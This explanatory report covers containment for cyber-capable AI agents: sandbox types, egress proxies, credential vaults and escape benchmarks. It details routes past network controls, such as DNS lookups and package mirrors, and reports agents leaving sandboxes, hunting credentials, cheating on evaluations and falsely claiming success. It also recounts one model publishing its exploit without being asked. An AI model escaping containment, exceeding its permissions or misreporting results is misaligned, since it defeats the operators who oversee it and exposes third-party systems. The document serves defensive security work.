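# Securing the systems around cyber-capable AI models: sandboxes, accounts and identity checks

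## What surrounds the model, and what can go wrong there?

A cyber-capable AI model is a language model that can find or exploit weaknesses in software with little human help. Companies use such models to check and repair their own code, and criminals can use them to break into other people's systems. A model itself only takes in and produces text. It reaches files and networks through a program that runs its commands in an isolated computing environment, and accounts determine who may use the model. Securing these surrounding systems is mostly ordinary computer security, except that the model inside them is good at finding holes in software.

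An agent is a model that has tools and works through a task in many steps. The agent runtime is everything the agent runs in, including its network connections, stored passwords and logs.

### One request, from the account to the network and back

Suppose a developer asks a model to find the bug in a library, a package of code that other programs reuse, and test a fix. She has signed in with a password, or her own program has presented an access key. Both are credentials, which prove a right of access. The provider, the company that offers the model, runs the account system. The customer decides which employees hold keys and where they keep them.

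The account already affects the answer she will get. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, refuses a broader range of cyber requests from accounts that OpenAI assesses as higher risk.

Her request then meets the provider's cyber safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), the company trains the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, and separate automatic classifiers monitor traffic for signs of suspicious activity. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own set of cyber jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a refusal, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Training alone therefore still leaves about one in twelve of these requests for other layers to catch.

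Classifiers run on top of a model, so a provider can remove them without changing the model itself. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 behaves like Mythos 5, the company's model without cyber restrictions, in more than 95% of sessions. In the other sessions, the classifiers intervene, sometimes on harmless requests.

After passing the checks, the request reaches the model, which cannot open a file or run a test itself. It can write a tool call, a structured piece of text that names a tool and gives its inputs. The harness, the program around the model, supplies the model's instructions, passes on its tool calls and returns the results. According to OpenAI, the harness behind its coding agent Codex first adds the user's input to the instructions it prepares for the model. The process is then a loop, which Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026) sets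 out in four steps: ask the model what to do, run the tool, feed the result back, repeat.

The loop may repeat many times during a bug fix. In an example from ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works*, the agent reads several files, runs the existing tests to see what fails, edits the code, runs the tests again, corrects a formatting error and tests once more. The model does the reasoning at each step, while the harness executes the commands, manages permissions and determines when the loop ends. The harness is also a natural place for a human check. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of how developers build agents, lists approval gates among the main dimensions of harness design, alongside isolation, permissions and logging. The provider may run the harness as a service, or the customer may write one and run it on its own machines.

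The commands run in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the agent's code can reach. This is usually a container, which shares the core of the host's operating system with other programs, or a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own core. The agent compiles the library, reproduces the bug and tries its fix in the sandbox. In Anthropic's hosted service, the harness sends the sandbox a tool name and an input, and gets back a string of text. Anthropic hosts the sandbox by default, but a customer can keep it on infrastructure the customer controls, often rented cloud machines, so that the agent's files and outgoing traffic stay inside the customer's boundary.

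Few sandboxes can do without a network, since the library probably depends on other packages that the agent has to fetch. Egress control is the set of rules on which outside addresses a sandbox may contact. The research environment that OpenAI describes in its technical report on a July 2026 security incident shows a common compromise. Its containers fetched software from an internal copy of the public package collections instead of contacting them directly. Some workloads could also read web pages through a controlled cache, and others were supposed to have no internet access. Each exception makes the agent more useful but also gives it another system to contact.

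If the fix works, the developer may want the agent to submit it to the code repository, which requires a credential. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a security flaw in the company's first design. The harness, log and sandbox shared one container, so code the model had just written ran next to the access tokens. An attacker who hid instructions in the agent's input (prompt injection) only had to get the model to read its own environment. With the tokens, the attacker could start new, unrestricted sessions.

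Least privilege means giving each program or person only the access its task needs. Anthropic's engineers considered this remedy insufficient because a narrow token protects a system only if the designer has correctly guessed what a clever model can do with it. They moved the harness out of the container and put the tokens for outside tools in a separate vault. When the agent calls one of these tools, a proxy fetches the token and makes the call, so the agent never handles the token.

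The test results go back the same way, from sandbox to harness to model, until the developer receives a patch and an explanation. A log records every model call, tool call and result. In Anthropic's design, the log is kept outside the process that runs the agent, so an engineer can reconstruct a run even after the sandbox has stopped running. Providers may also monitor the traffic as it passes. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes monitoring all of Astra's tool use in external deployment for misaligned behaviour.

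When a government institute or a testing firm tests a model, it supplies and controls the sandbox and the network, and the provider relies on it to report any faults. OpenAI (2026) learned from Irregular, a security testing firm, that a misconfiguration had given its models internet access in exercises that were supposed to be offline.

### Why cyber skill raises the stakes

The sandbox, the package server and the proxy are also software, so a model that can find an unknown flaw in the developer's library may be able to find one in the systems that confine it. OpenAI's test agents used zero-days (flaws unknown to those who could fix them) in the package server on their way to intruding on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI now advises organisations to assume that models may attack the control environment.

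AI models became much better at breaking into computer networks during 2026. The clearest recent measure comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests whether models can break into simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, unaided. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gave results for Zero Energy, its hardest range to date, which unlike earlier ranges had no deliberate weak path for the model to find. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 runs that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. According to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, the newest model's median solve took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

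Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes the test's limits. No security team was watching or responding, so the result doesn't show whether a model could avoid detection. The range was smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems or real users. A setup error also gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI intended, roughly as if an intruder already had a foothold. The error weakens the result as evidence about breaking in from outside, but it matters less for containment, because an agent in a sandbox already starts inside somebody's infrastructure.

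Results on real products are more mixed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* includes a suite of challenges that give models security objectives on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra's success rate was 63% on the easy challenges and 39% on the hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top class, "Elite".

OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical", the highest level of cyber capability in its risk framework. A model meets OpenAI's definition if it can find unknown flaws, up to the most severe, in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working exploits without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only the broad goal. AISI thinks its results support the rating.

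### Three dangers

The agent, its user, or someone who should have no access can cause problems in this chain, and different layers have to deal with each.

| Danger | Example | Layers that should stop it | Who runs them |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent leaves its permitted bounds | While fixing a library, the agent logs in to a stranger's server to look for the answer | Sandbox, egress control, narrow credentials, monitoring | Whoever hosts the runtime: provider, customer or testing firm |
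| A user has bad intent | A customer asks for a working attack on another company | Account and identity checks, cyber safeguards, monitoring | Provider |
| An outsider takes over an agent or account | Text hidden in a file redirects the agent, or a thief uses a stolen key | Protected credentials, least privilege, login security, the model's resistance to planted instructions | Customer and provider |

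An agent can go out of bounds without anyone intending harm, because a prohibited action may be the shortest way to finish its task. AISI found that every model it tested tried to cheat in its cyber evaluations at least some of the time, by taking out-of-scope or prohibited actions to reach the goal. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* reports rates of 12.6% of runs for GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also went out of bounds and reached real systems during security evaluations. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) notes that most of them got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials. These incidents suggest that ordinary security lapses are a more likely cause of trouble than sophisticated escapes.

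A provider's checks for malicious users cover only part of the problem. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The agency attributes the falling cost of such attacks largely to freely available hacking frameworks combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". An attacker can run an open model on their own machine, where there is no account to suspend and no provider's classifier to block requests. A reseller sells access to a provider's model through accounts that the buyer did not open, so any identity check the provider made was on someone else.

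An outsider can also gain access without the provider's permission, by using prompt injection to take over an agent that already has access or a stolen key to enter an account in good standing. Either way, the attacker can do whatever the rightful user had allowed, so the customer's choices about permissions matter a great deal. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resists prompt injection significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol did. This makes a takeover less likely but doesn't limit the damage if one succeeds.

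### Why providers and testers switch safeguards off

AISI ran Zero Energy with the models' cyber safeguards disabled, which is normal practice. If a model refuses a hacking task, the tester cannot tell whether the model has the skill to do it. A determined attacker may get around the refusal or steal the model, so the provider needs to know what the model can do without safeguards. OpenAI says it ran an internal test of exploit-writing without its production classifiers to estimate the model's maximum ability and design safeguards to match. Results like AISI's therefore do not describe the product that an ordinary subscriber can use.

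Another reason some paying customers get weaker safeguards is that a classifier strict enough to stop attackers will often stop defenders too. Both can make the same request, such as OpenAI's example, "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could be the start of a repair or of a break-in. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that by August 2026 many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI responded with a more permissive version of GPT-5.6 Sol for defenders it had vetted. When Hugging Face urgently needed to analyse the July intrusion, the guardrails on American models interfered, so it turned to GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

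Both practices increase reliance on other layers of security. In a capability test, a model that may be stronger than anything on the market runs with its cyber safeguards reduced, so the sandbox, the egress rules and the people watching the logs have to contain it. After July, OpenAI concluded that no single control deserves full trust and that each security goal needs several overlapping, independent controls. Independence is difficult to achieve. If one package server both supplies packages to the sandbox and enforces the limit on outside traffic, a single flaw in it defeats the limit, however many rules the server applies.

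OpenAI still monitors the customers it has vetted to use its more permissive models, but it relies mainly on its judgement about who they are. That judgement offers protection only while the approved person is the one using the account. A thief who takes over the account also gets the relaxed safeguards.

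## How does a sandbox contain an agent?

To contain an agent on its host machine, a sandbox has to control the agent's use of the kernel, the core of the operating system, which manages memory, files, devices and network connections. An ordinary program has to make a system call to use any of these, and the kernel carries out or refuses the request. Sandboxes differ mainly in which kernel handles the agent's system calls: the host's own, a substitute, or a separate one inside a virtual machine.

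*SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) treats the boundary with the host and the boundary with the network as separate problems. An agent that can't escape its virtual machine to reach the host can still attack someone else's server if the machine has an open internet connection. Many agents have no sandbox. In Prasakis's informal survey, fewer than 40% of the 68 people who used coding agents ran them in one.

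### From a restricted process to a separate machine

The lightest method is to restrict an ordinary process on the host. Linux namespaces limit which files, processes and network connections a process can see. Resource limits cap its memory and processor time, and system-call filters block requests to the kernel that it has no reason to make. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a sandbox for coding agents built from system-call filters and Landlock, a Linux feature that restricts which files and network ports a process may use. The sandbox added about 5 milliseconds to the start of each command and did not slow the Redis database in a speed test.

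Sandlock is fast because the agent's code runs on the host's kernel, but this is also its main weakness. A flaw in any system call that the filter permits could give the agent control of the whole host, including the user's files and keys and any other sandboxes on it. Wang and Zheng exclude kernel flaws from the attacks that Sandlock is meant to stop.

A container combines such restrictions with a file system of its own. The agent can install software and change system files as if it had a machine to itself, but it still shares the host's kernel, so even an accident can affect other containers on the same machine. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform on which the Chinese company DeepSeek trains its agents. One agent there crashed a kernel by running an ordinary file search that triggered a kernel bug. The software that starts containers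 can also have flaws. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) cites a flaw in runc, a widely used program of this kind, that let a specially crafted container reach the host's files until developers patched it. Capable models can already find and exploit known container weaknesses.

gVisor keeps the container but puts a substitute kernel between the agent and the host. This substitute, the Sentry, is an ordinary program that reimplements Linux's system calls. Bogomolov (2023), in *Releasing Systrap*, explains that when the agent's code tries to read a file, gVisor intercepts the call and handles it with its own version, so the code never calls the host's kernel directly. gVisor also gives each container a Gofer, a separate process that provides access to files. An attacker who finds a flaw in the Sentry gains a process that itself runs under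 a strict system-call filter. To take the host, the attacker would usually need a second flaw.

How much a sandbox slows an agent depends on the work. According to gVisor's *Performance Guide*, calculations and memory access run at full speed, while system calls, file operations and networking slow down. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a healthcare deployment, reports an extra 2 to 5 milliseconds for each new network connection and 20 to 40% more time for reading files in sequence. Both delays are small compared with the half-second to three seconds that the agent waits for each answer from its model. gVisor (2021) reports that after engineers at the Chinese payments company Ant tuned the system, 70% of applications ran with less than 1% overhead and another 25% with less than 3%. Compiling software slows down more because it makes many system calls.

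A microVM gives the agent its own complete Linux kernel. Firecracker, which Amazon uses in its cloud, and Kata Containers both work this way, using the processor's virtualisation features to separate the microVM from the host. An agent that takes over its kernel still controls only its own virtual machine. That machine shares the host's physical hardware and depends on host software to run it and supply its virtual disk and network. A flaw in that software could expose the host and every other virtual machine on it, but Firecracker is a much smaller target than a full kernel because it emulates only a few devices.

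Published start-up times for microVMs differ widely. Wang and Zheng list about 100 milliseconds for Firecracker, 200 for gVisor and 300 for Docker, the most common container system. *Goldilocks Isolation* (2025), a paper about Edera's competing product, gives 2.4 seconds for Firecracker, 1.9 for Kata, 0.68 for gVisor and 0.57 for Docker. The paper timed the complete start of a container inside the virtual machine, whereas lower figures for Firecracker generally cover only the machine's boot. An agent can't begin work until the container is ready, so the higher figures are closer to the delay a user would notice.

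A two-second delay hardly matters for many agents. *Readie* (2026) replayed recorded agent tasks in a sandbox that starts faster. Short questions about a single data file finished 13 times faster, but longer data-analysis tasks finished only 1.2 times faster. Half of DeepSeek's microVMs last more than 15 minutes, and 2.4 seconds is less than 0.3% of that time.

Memory use is the more serious drawback. Huang and colleagues report stable operation with 3,200 containers on one server, but only 800 microVMs. Each microVM wastes some memory by keeping its own copy of files that the host has already loaded. When they let the microVMs share one copy, peak memory use fell by 40%. *Sandman* (2026), a description of another training platform, points out that operators also need physical servers, or rented cloud machines that allow one virtual machine to run inside another.

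The strongest isolation is a separate physical machine, which shares no kernel, memory or virtualisation software with anything valuable. An agent that takes over that machine completely gains access to it and to whatever its network connections and credentials can reach. DeepSeek keeps its sandboxes on separate machines from the servers that train its models, with a single gateway between the two groups. Giving each agent a whole machine would be wasteful, since about 90% of DeepSeek's sandboxes use on average no more than 5% of the processor capacity they request. The company therefore runs its containers inside virtual machines, so an agent that escapes from a container is still inside a virtual machine.

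It is hard to say how much safer each step is, because researchers almost never test isolation designs against one another on a shared benchmark, according to Rashidi's survey of 39 papers. The ranking from weakest to strongest is based mostly on how much software could contain a flaw.

### Controlling the network

None of these methods determines which outside addresses the agent may contact. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a training platform that enforces network rules in a separate component, so the same rules apply whether a sandbox uses gVisor or a microVM.

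The simplest rule is to give the agent no network access. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a microVM without a network card, where everything that enters or leaves passes through a few channels that the host controls. An agent can still edit, compile and test whatever it had at the start, but it can't fetch a missing package.

An allowlist permits named destinations and refuses the rest. Basic versions check only the numerical address and port of a connection. According to *AgentBouncer* (2026), they can't distinguish installing a package from sending stolen data to an attacker, because both are encrypted connections to some address on the usual web port. Checking the domain name is better, but *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026), which describes a system for testing coding agents, notes that allowing a domain still gives access to the whole service. An agent allowed to download from a code-hosting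 site may also be able to upload to it.

A filtering proxy closes part of this gap. All traffic passes through the proxy, which reads each request, so it can permit downloads from a site and refuse uploads to the same site. The proxy in *Avalon-M1* (2026) applies rules on host, path and request type, and refuses anything that no rule allows. To read encrypted traffic, a proxy has to present its own certificates, and some tools reject these until an engineer configures the tools to accept them.

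The agent must also be unable to bypass the proxy. Many systems direct programs to a proxy through a setting inside the sandbox, but *Arctic-SWE* (2026) points out that the model can see and remove this setting. The network itself therefore has to block every other route, including domain-name lookups. Ghosh cites a case that OpenAI reported in September 2026, in which a research agent used such lookups to reach an outside chatbot because the network filter did not cover them. In Tracekit Box, the host does the lookups and the sandbox can't make any.

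Sometimes a sandbox doesn't enforce its stated rule. During a live check of the Sandman platform, all six sandboxes labelled "egress-denied" reached the internet because the software that created them had never installed the guard. *Arctic-SWE* describes a simple precaution: each sandbox tries a forbidden connection when it starts, and the run stops if the attempt succeeds. Such a test would probably have exposed the fault in Sandman. Blocking unwanted traffic in both directions raised Sandman's median time to create a sandbox from 2.2 to 3.7 seconds.

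### Package mirrors as an indirect route

OpenAI's internal copy of the public package collections is a package mirror. A mirror supplies packages and lets the operator keep their versions fixed and log each download. How well a mirror contains the agent depends on how the mirror gets its packages.

A frozen mirror holds only what the operator copied in advance. Other mirrors fetch a missing item from the internet when someone requests it. This is convenient, but it undermines the network rules, because an agent that may contact only the mirror can make the mirror contact the internet. The agent can send information out in the name of the item it requests, and the reply can bring in material that nobody approved.

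DeepSeek's agents found such routes while looking for answers to their tasks. Some searched the network for reachable mirrors. Others got code from GitHub through a service that supplies modules for the Go programming language, or installed newer releases of a package that already contained the function they were supposed to write. The *Avalon-M1* training team noticed a similar problem with the public Go service, which offers later versions of the code the agent has to repair. Ghosh warns that a service that fetches content on an agent's behalf can also send out data from the agent's workspace.

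In these cases the services worked as designed. If the server also has a flaw, an agent may be able to run its own code there and use the server's network access directly, as OpenAI's test agents did with a package service in July 2026. The server therefore needs outbound rules as strict as the sandbox's. A separate process can fill the server from an approved list, so that a request from a sandbox never triggers a download from outside. *Who Grades the Agent?* also restricts its intermediaries, using firewall rules that stop them from reaching the host or private network addresses even if an attacker has taken them over.

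### Keys and leftovers

An agent can send any credential it can read to any place it can contact. One solution is to keep credentials out of the sandbox, as Anthropic's vault does with tokens. In Ghosh's version, the sandbox holds a placeholder for each key. When the agent sends a request to a host that the operator has tied to that key, a proxy outside the sandbox inserts the real value. The system also omits files that usually contain credentials, such as private login keys, from the agent's copy of the project. The agent can't steal the key, but it can still use it for anything the permitted host allows, so the key should carry few rights.

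On a rented cloud machine, programs can contact an internal address called the metadata service, which can supply keys to the customer's cloud account. If a sandbox can reach this address, the agent inside may obtain keys that nobody meant to give it. Sandman, Arctic-SWE and Tracekit Box all block access to the address.

A leaked credential can do less damage if it expires quickly. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) recommends short-lived tokens that work for only one service instead of permanent keys. Rashidi describes a scheme that withdraws each permission as soon as the agent finishes the subtask that needed it.

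Separate runs also need separate credentials. If two otherwise unconnected sandboxes use the same account with a model provider, an agent in one can leave files in the account's storage for an agent in the other to collect. Some providers also run web searches or code for the account, and this traffic bypasses the sandbox's proxy. The relay in *Who Grades the Agent?* blocks both routes by forwarding only requests for the model's answers, unless the operator allows others.

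Anything left in a sandbox can affect the next task run there. DeepSeek's agents searched logs and system files for leftover answers, and an agent under an attacker's control could leave an altered tool for the next agent. Podala Narasimha advises using one sandbox per session and discarding it afterwards. To preserve the useful work, Tracekit Box exports it as a patch, a list of changes that the host checks file by file. Changes to files that control automated builds need explicit consent, because those files can cause code to run later, outside the sandbox.

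### A worked example: installing packages and running tests

In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) measured how much restrictions hinder coding agents in work such as installing a project's packages, changing code and running tests. They ran 12 agents on 89 command-line tasks, three times each, under three configurations. The loosest gave the agent root access (full administrator rights), a writable file system and an open network. The second removed only root access. The strictest also limited file writing and network access, following common company security rules.

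The table compares the loosest and strictest configurations. The strict column adds Ghosh's rules on reading, credentials and clean-up, because Davidovich and colleagues restricted changes to files but let the agent read them all.

| | Loose | Strict | What the restriction costs the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Every file, including stored keys | The project and system files, without credential files | Tests that expect a local key need a placeholder or a substitute |
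| Write | Anywhere | Project, temporary and cache folders | Tools end up in unusual places, where other programs may not find them |
| Administrator rights | Full | None, and no way to regain them | The agent can't install system packages in the normal way |
| Contact | Any address | 205 approved domains through a proxy; no private addresses or metadata service | The agent must find substitutes for packages hosted elsewhere; one of the 89 tasks became impossible for this reason alone |
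| Credentials | Real keys in the sandbox | Placeholders, with the real keys outside | Someone must list which hosts each key is for |
| After the task | The sandbox stays | Only a checked patch and a log survive | Each task repeats the set-up, and someone must approve sensitive changes |

Under the strict configuration, every agent's success rate fell, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and the average cost per task rose by 16% to 167%. Seven tasks became impossible. On the other 82, average success fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. Most of that drop came from removing root access, which alone lowered success to 66.9%. The limits on writing and network contact together lowered it by another 1.8 points. An operator could probably recover more of the lost success by installing common system packages in advance than by opening the network.

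When the agents met a restriction, they usually looked for another way to do the task instead of giving up, for example by building a blocked tool from its source code. On one task that the researchers ran 100 times per configuration, the restrictions hardly changed the success rate but almost tripled the median cost. On another, they reduced the success rate from 90% to 29%. Davidovich and colleagues measured how the restrictions affect task success and cost, but not whether they stop attacks. Their strict network rule is still fairly permissive because the 205 allowed domains include public package sites, which an agent could use in ways the operator did not intend.

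The operator can tighten this rule without making installation impossible. Wang and Zheng observe that installing packages requires the network, but that the tests that follow should run without it. The sandbox could therefore start with access to a frozen mirror and lose it before the tests run. *Avalon-M1* makes a similar switch between preparing a sandbox and handing it to the agent, and the work continues only once the new rules are in force. One drawback is that if a test needs a package that nobody installed, the developer has to return to the installation stage.

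### Independent layers

The main design principle, which OpenAI drew from the July incident, is to use several layers that don't fail together. Podala Narasimha assumes that an attacker already controls the agent and requires every safeguard to hold in that case. For each later layer, the question is which of the others still work if the agent breaks it.

Many systems have a supervisor, a program that applies the network and file rules, holds the keys and writes the log. If the supervisor runs in the same virtual machine as the agent, an agent that takes over the machine's kernel defeats all of these protections at once. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) puts the supervisor in a second virtual machine, which the processor's hardware isolates from both the agent and the host. The prototype also anchors the log in an outside record, so anyone who takes over the supervisor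 can't secretly rewrite earlier entries. It lost 51 to 70% of its network throughput, although the researchers expect little effect on typical agent tasks.

A shared credential can undo the separation just as easily. If one administrator key controls the proxy, the sandbox settings and the log storage, anyone who steals it can switch off all three, however well they are isolated from one another. Podala Narasimha's design avoids one version of this problem. Agents normally act on a company's systems through a gateway, but the systems also block certain actions, such as deleting a running service. An agent that bypasses the gateway with a stolen token still can't take those actions.

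Whether two layers are independent depends on the fault. DeepSeek runs containers inside virtual machines. Each virtual machine has its own kernel, so it provides a second layer of protection against a kernel flaw. Neither layer protects against a package mirror with open internet access, because the agent can reach the mirror without escaping from either.

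## Can current models break out of common sandboxes?

Current models can usually break out of a badly configured or unpatched container if a user tells them to try. There is much less evidence on well-maintained sandboxes. A model's success when told to escape also doesn't show how often it would do so unprompted.

The main evidence on containers comes from SandboxEscapeBench, a public test that the University of Oxford and AISI released in March 2026. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain et al., 2026) describes the test and its results, including an update on models released in the following two months.

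### How SandboxEscapeBench works

SandboxEscapeBench tests whether a model can break out of a container. The container runs inside a second sandbox, a virtual machine with no known weaknesses, so a model that gets out is still confined. The researchers hide a short piece of text, the flag, in the virtual machine's file system, where the model can read it only by getting out of the container.

The flag also makes scoring reliable, because a run counts as a success only if the model submits the flag's exact text. Some models' own reports would have been misleading. DeepSeek-R1, for example, wrongly claimed success in 87% of the failed runs that the researchers checked for false claims.

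Each of the 18 scenarios contains a deliberate weakness of a kind that security researchers have already documented:

- Four concern orchestration, the software that manages large numbers of containers. One example is an account with more rights than it needs.
- Eight concern the container runtime, the program that starts and runs each container. Most are configuration mistakes that give the container too much power over its host.
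- Six concern the kernel. Most are old flaws that later versions of Linux have fixed.

The prompt tells the model that it is in a container and has to get out, but not which weakness is present. The model has a command line and, in most scenarios, administrator rights inside the container. Nobody watches for the attack or tries to stop it. Each model gets five runs per scenario.

### Success by difficulty

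A security expert rated each scenario's difficulty from 1 to 5, based on how long a professional would need. Two other experts rated the scenarios independently and largely agreed. The table shows the share of runs in which each of four models escaped.

| Difficulty | Scenarios | Expert's time | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Under 10 minutes | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
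| 2 | 3 | 10 to 30 minutes | 100% | 100% | 87% | 100% |
| 3 | 7 | 30 minutes to 2 hours | 41% | 41% | 66% | 86% |
| 4 | 2 | 30 minutes to 1 hour | 0% | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| 5 | 3 | 1 to 2 hours | 0% | 14% | 47% | 87% |
| All | 18 | | 49% | 52% | 64% | 84% |

GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the short pieces of text a model reads and writes) per run. The two newer models could use 100 million, so some of their advantage may come from the higher limit.

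The easiest scenarios matter most in practice. They involve mistakes that easily arise in developer tools, improvised test set-ups and quickly built prototypes, according to AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*. Even weak models can exploit some of these mistakes. In Inspect Evals' *SandboxBench*, a separate, older test, the small model GPT-4o-mini escaped from five of seven misconfigured containers, although its prompts included hints.

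Mythos Preview solved every SandboxEscapeBench scenario at least once in its five runs. Anthropic announced the model less than five months after releasing Opus 4.5, so the benchmark went from difficult to nearly exhausted in that time. The result for difficulty 4 is less certain than the others because it comes from only ten runs, with a 95% confidence interval of 11% to 60%.

In all 14 of Mythos Preview's failed runs, the agent had crashed the sandbox while attempting an exploit and could no longer run commands. The same happened in 47% to 65% of failures by GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 Pro and Opus 4.6. Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failure because it would attract attention in a real deployment and end the agent's run. But a crash can still do damage. In the longer runs, 18 crashes made the outer virtual machine unresponsive, which would also have stopped any other work on it.

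A low escape rate does not always mean low ability. GPT-5.2 escaped in only 27% of runs, far less often than the older GPT-5. But it refused four of the 18 tasks at the start and gave up early in 92% of its failed runs, so its low escape rate isn't good evidence that the sandbox is strong.

### Cost and computing effort

Many of the original runs cost about $1 each, so an attacker could afford hundreds of attempts. Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each tenfold increase in the budget added a similar number of percentage points. With the newer models, success on the harder scenarios levelled off before the budget ran out. The crashes largely explain this, so it may not reflect a limit on the models' skill.

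The best way to divide a budget among attempts depends on the weakness. In some scenarios, a model needed one long, continuous attempt to work through the necessary steps. In others, successful runs varied widely in length, and several short attempts might work better.

Marchand and colleagues also told two models which weakness to look for. With larger budgets, the hint roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success on hard tasks but made little difference to GPT-5. For some models, then, finding the weakness is much of the work, and an attacker who already knows a system's faults could save a hijacked agent that work.

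### Patched sandboxes and newer models

Every successful breakout in AISI's first results exploited a weakness that was already public. Operators can remove such weaknesses by configuring containers carefully and installing patches promptly, but they can still miss some. The researchers building the benchmark left four unintended escape routes, even though they were designing a test of escapes. Models found these routes, two of which used default login details for the virtual machine, and the researchers then closed all four.

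Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview reports that an outside tester tried an early version of the model in a properly configured sandbox with modern patches, and the model found no new way out. This is encouraging, but it is only a lower limit on the model's ability, because performance was still improving when the model reached the token limit. The same document reports that Mythos Preview can find and exploit zero-days in major operating systems without help. Good patching therefore doesn't rule out an escape, as OpenAI's July incident showed.

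The newest models in the benchmark paper date from spring 2026, and models have improved since then. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 match or exceed Mythos 5 on its internal cyber tests. The public scenarios can't measure much of this progress because Mythos Preview had already solved them all. AISI also keeps a private set of scenarios for its own evaluations.

SandboxEscapeBench tests only escapes from a container to its host, so its scores don't measure how well a microVM or other virtual machine would contain a model. Marchand and colleagues recommend treating an ordinary Docker container as insufficient by default. They cite guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which recommends a virtual machine as the minimum, with a restricted container inside it.

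The benchmark also doesn't measure information leaks that happen without an escape. In a separate test, AISI asked an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, to learn what it could about its sandbox. The agent identified the organisation running it, the cloud provider and the full name of an employee, whose username appeared in the container's network settings. An operator can prevent this kind of leak by removing identifying names from the sandbox before the agent starts.

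### The Mythos Preview containment test

The best-known escape by a Claude model happened during a test described in Anthropic's April 2026 system card. A simulated user gave an early internal version of Mythos Preview a secured sandbox computer and told the model to try to escape and to find a way to message the researcher running the test.

The sandbox was supposed to allow access to only a few chosen services. The model developed what Anthropic calls a moderately sophisticated exploit in several steps and gained broad internet access. It then emailed the researcher, who was not expecting the message.

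Up to this point, the model had done what the user asked. It then posted details of its exploit on several hard-to-find but public websites without being asked, which Anthropic describes as an effort to demonstrate success. This step was arguably more worrying than the escape, because publishing a working method could have helped other people attack the same system.

The sandbox was separate from the computers that ran the model and stored its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. According to Anthropic, the model did not show that it could reach the weights or any internal company systems. The network limit failed against a capable model that was trying to break it, but the test didn't measure how often the model would try without being asked.

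### Escapes that nobody asked for

Anthropic has also seen models try to break out without being asked. During internal use, early versions of Mythos Preview searched the computer's process data for credentials and tried to get around their sandboxes. In several cases, they reached resources that Anthropic had deliberately withheld. The company counted a few dozen significant incidents of various kinds, nearly all involving early versions. After investigating, it was fairly confident that the models were taking reckless shortcuts to finish their tasks and had no hidden goals. In a May 2026 engineering article, Anthropic also describes Claude models that "helpfully" escaped a sandbox to complete a task.

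Incidents alone don't show how often models break out of sandboxes, because they depend on how people happened to use the models. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test that Anthropic built to study this behaviour. Siren gives a model a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox and places something useful outside, such as a file or a credential. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report on the test, reports that Siren has 26 flawed sandboxes, including containers, gVisor and virtual machines, and more than 1,700 scenarios. It adds that the instructions may stress urgency or ask the model to search for something, but never tell it to leave the sandbox or permit it to use what is outside.

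The Claude 5.5 models and Mythos 5.2 reached outside the sandbox, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of cases. The more serious behaviour, using what they found without good justification, was much rarer. Loupia (2026), in *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe*, gives rates of 0.6% to 1.6%, compared with 25.8% for Mythos 5. Anthropic has not fully established why the newer models do better.

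When the prompt described the sandbox and its limits and told the model to stop and report if it lacked permission, attempts to reach outside it fell by 68% to 96%, depending on the model. The rate for the newest models dropped to about 2% or less.

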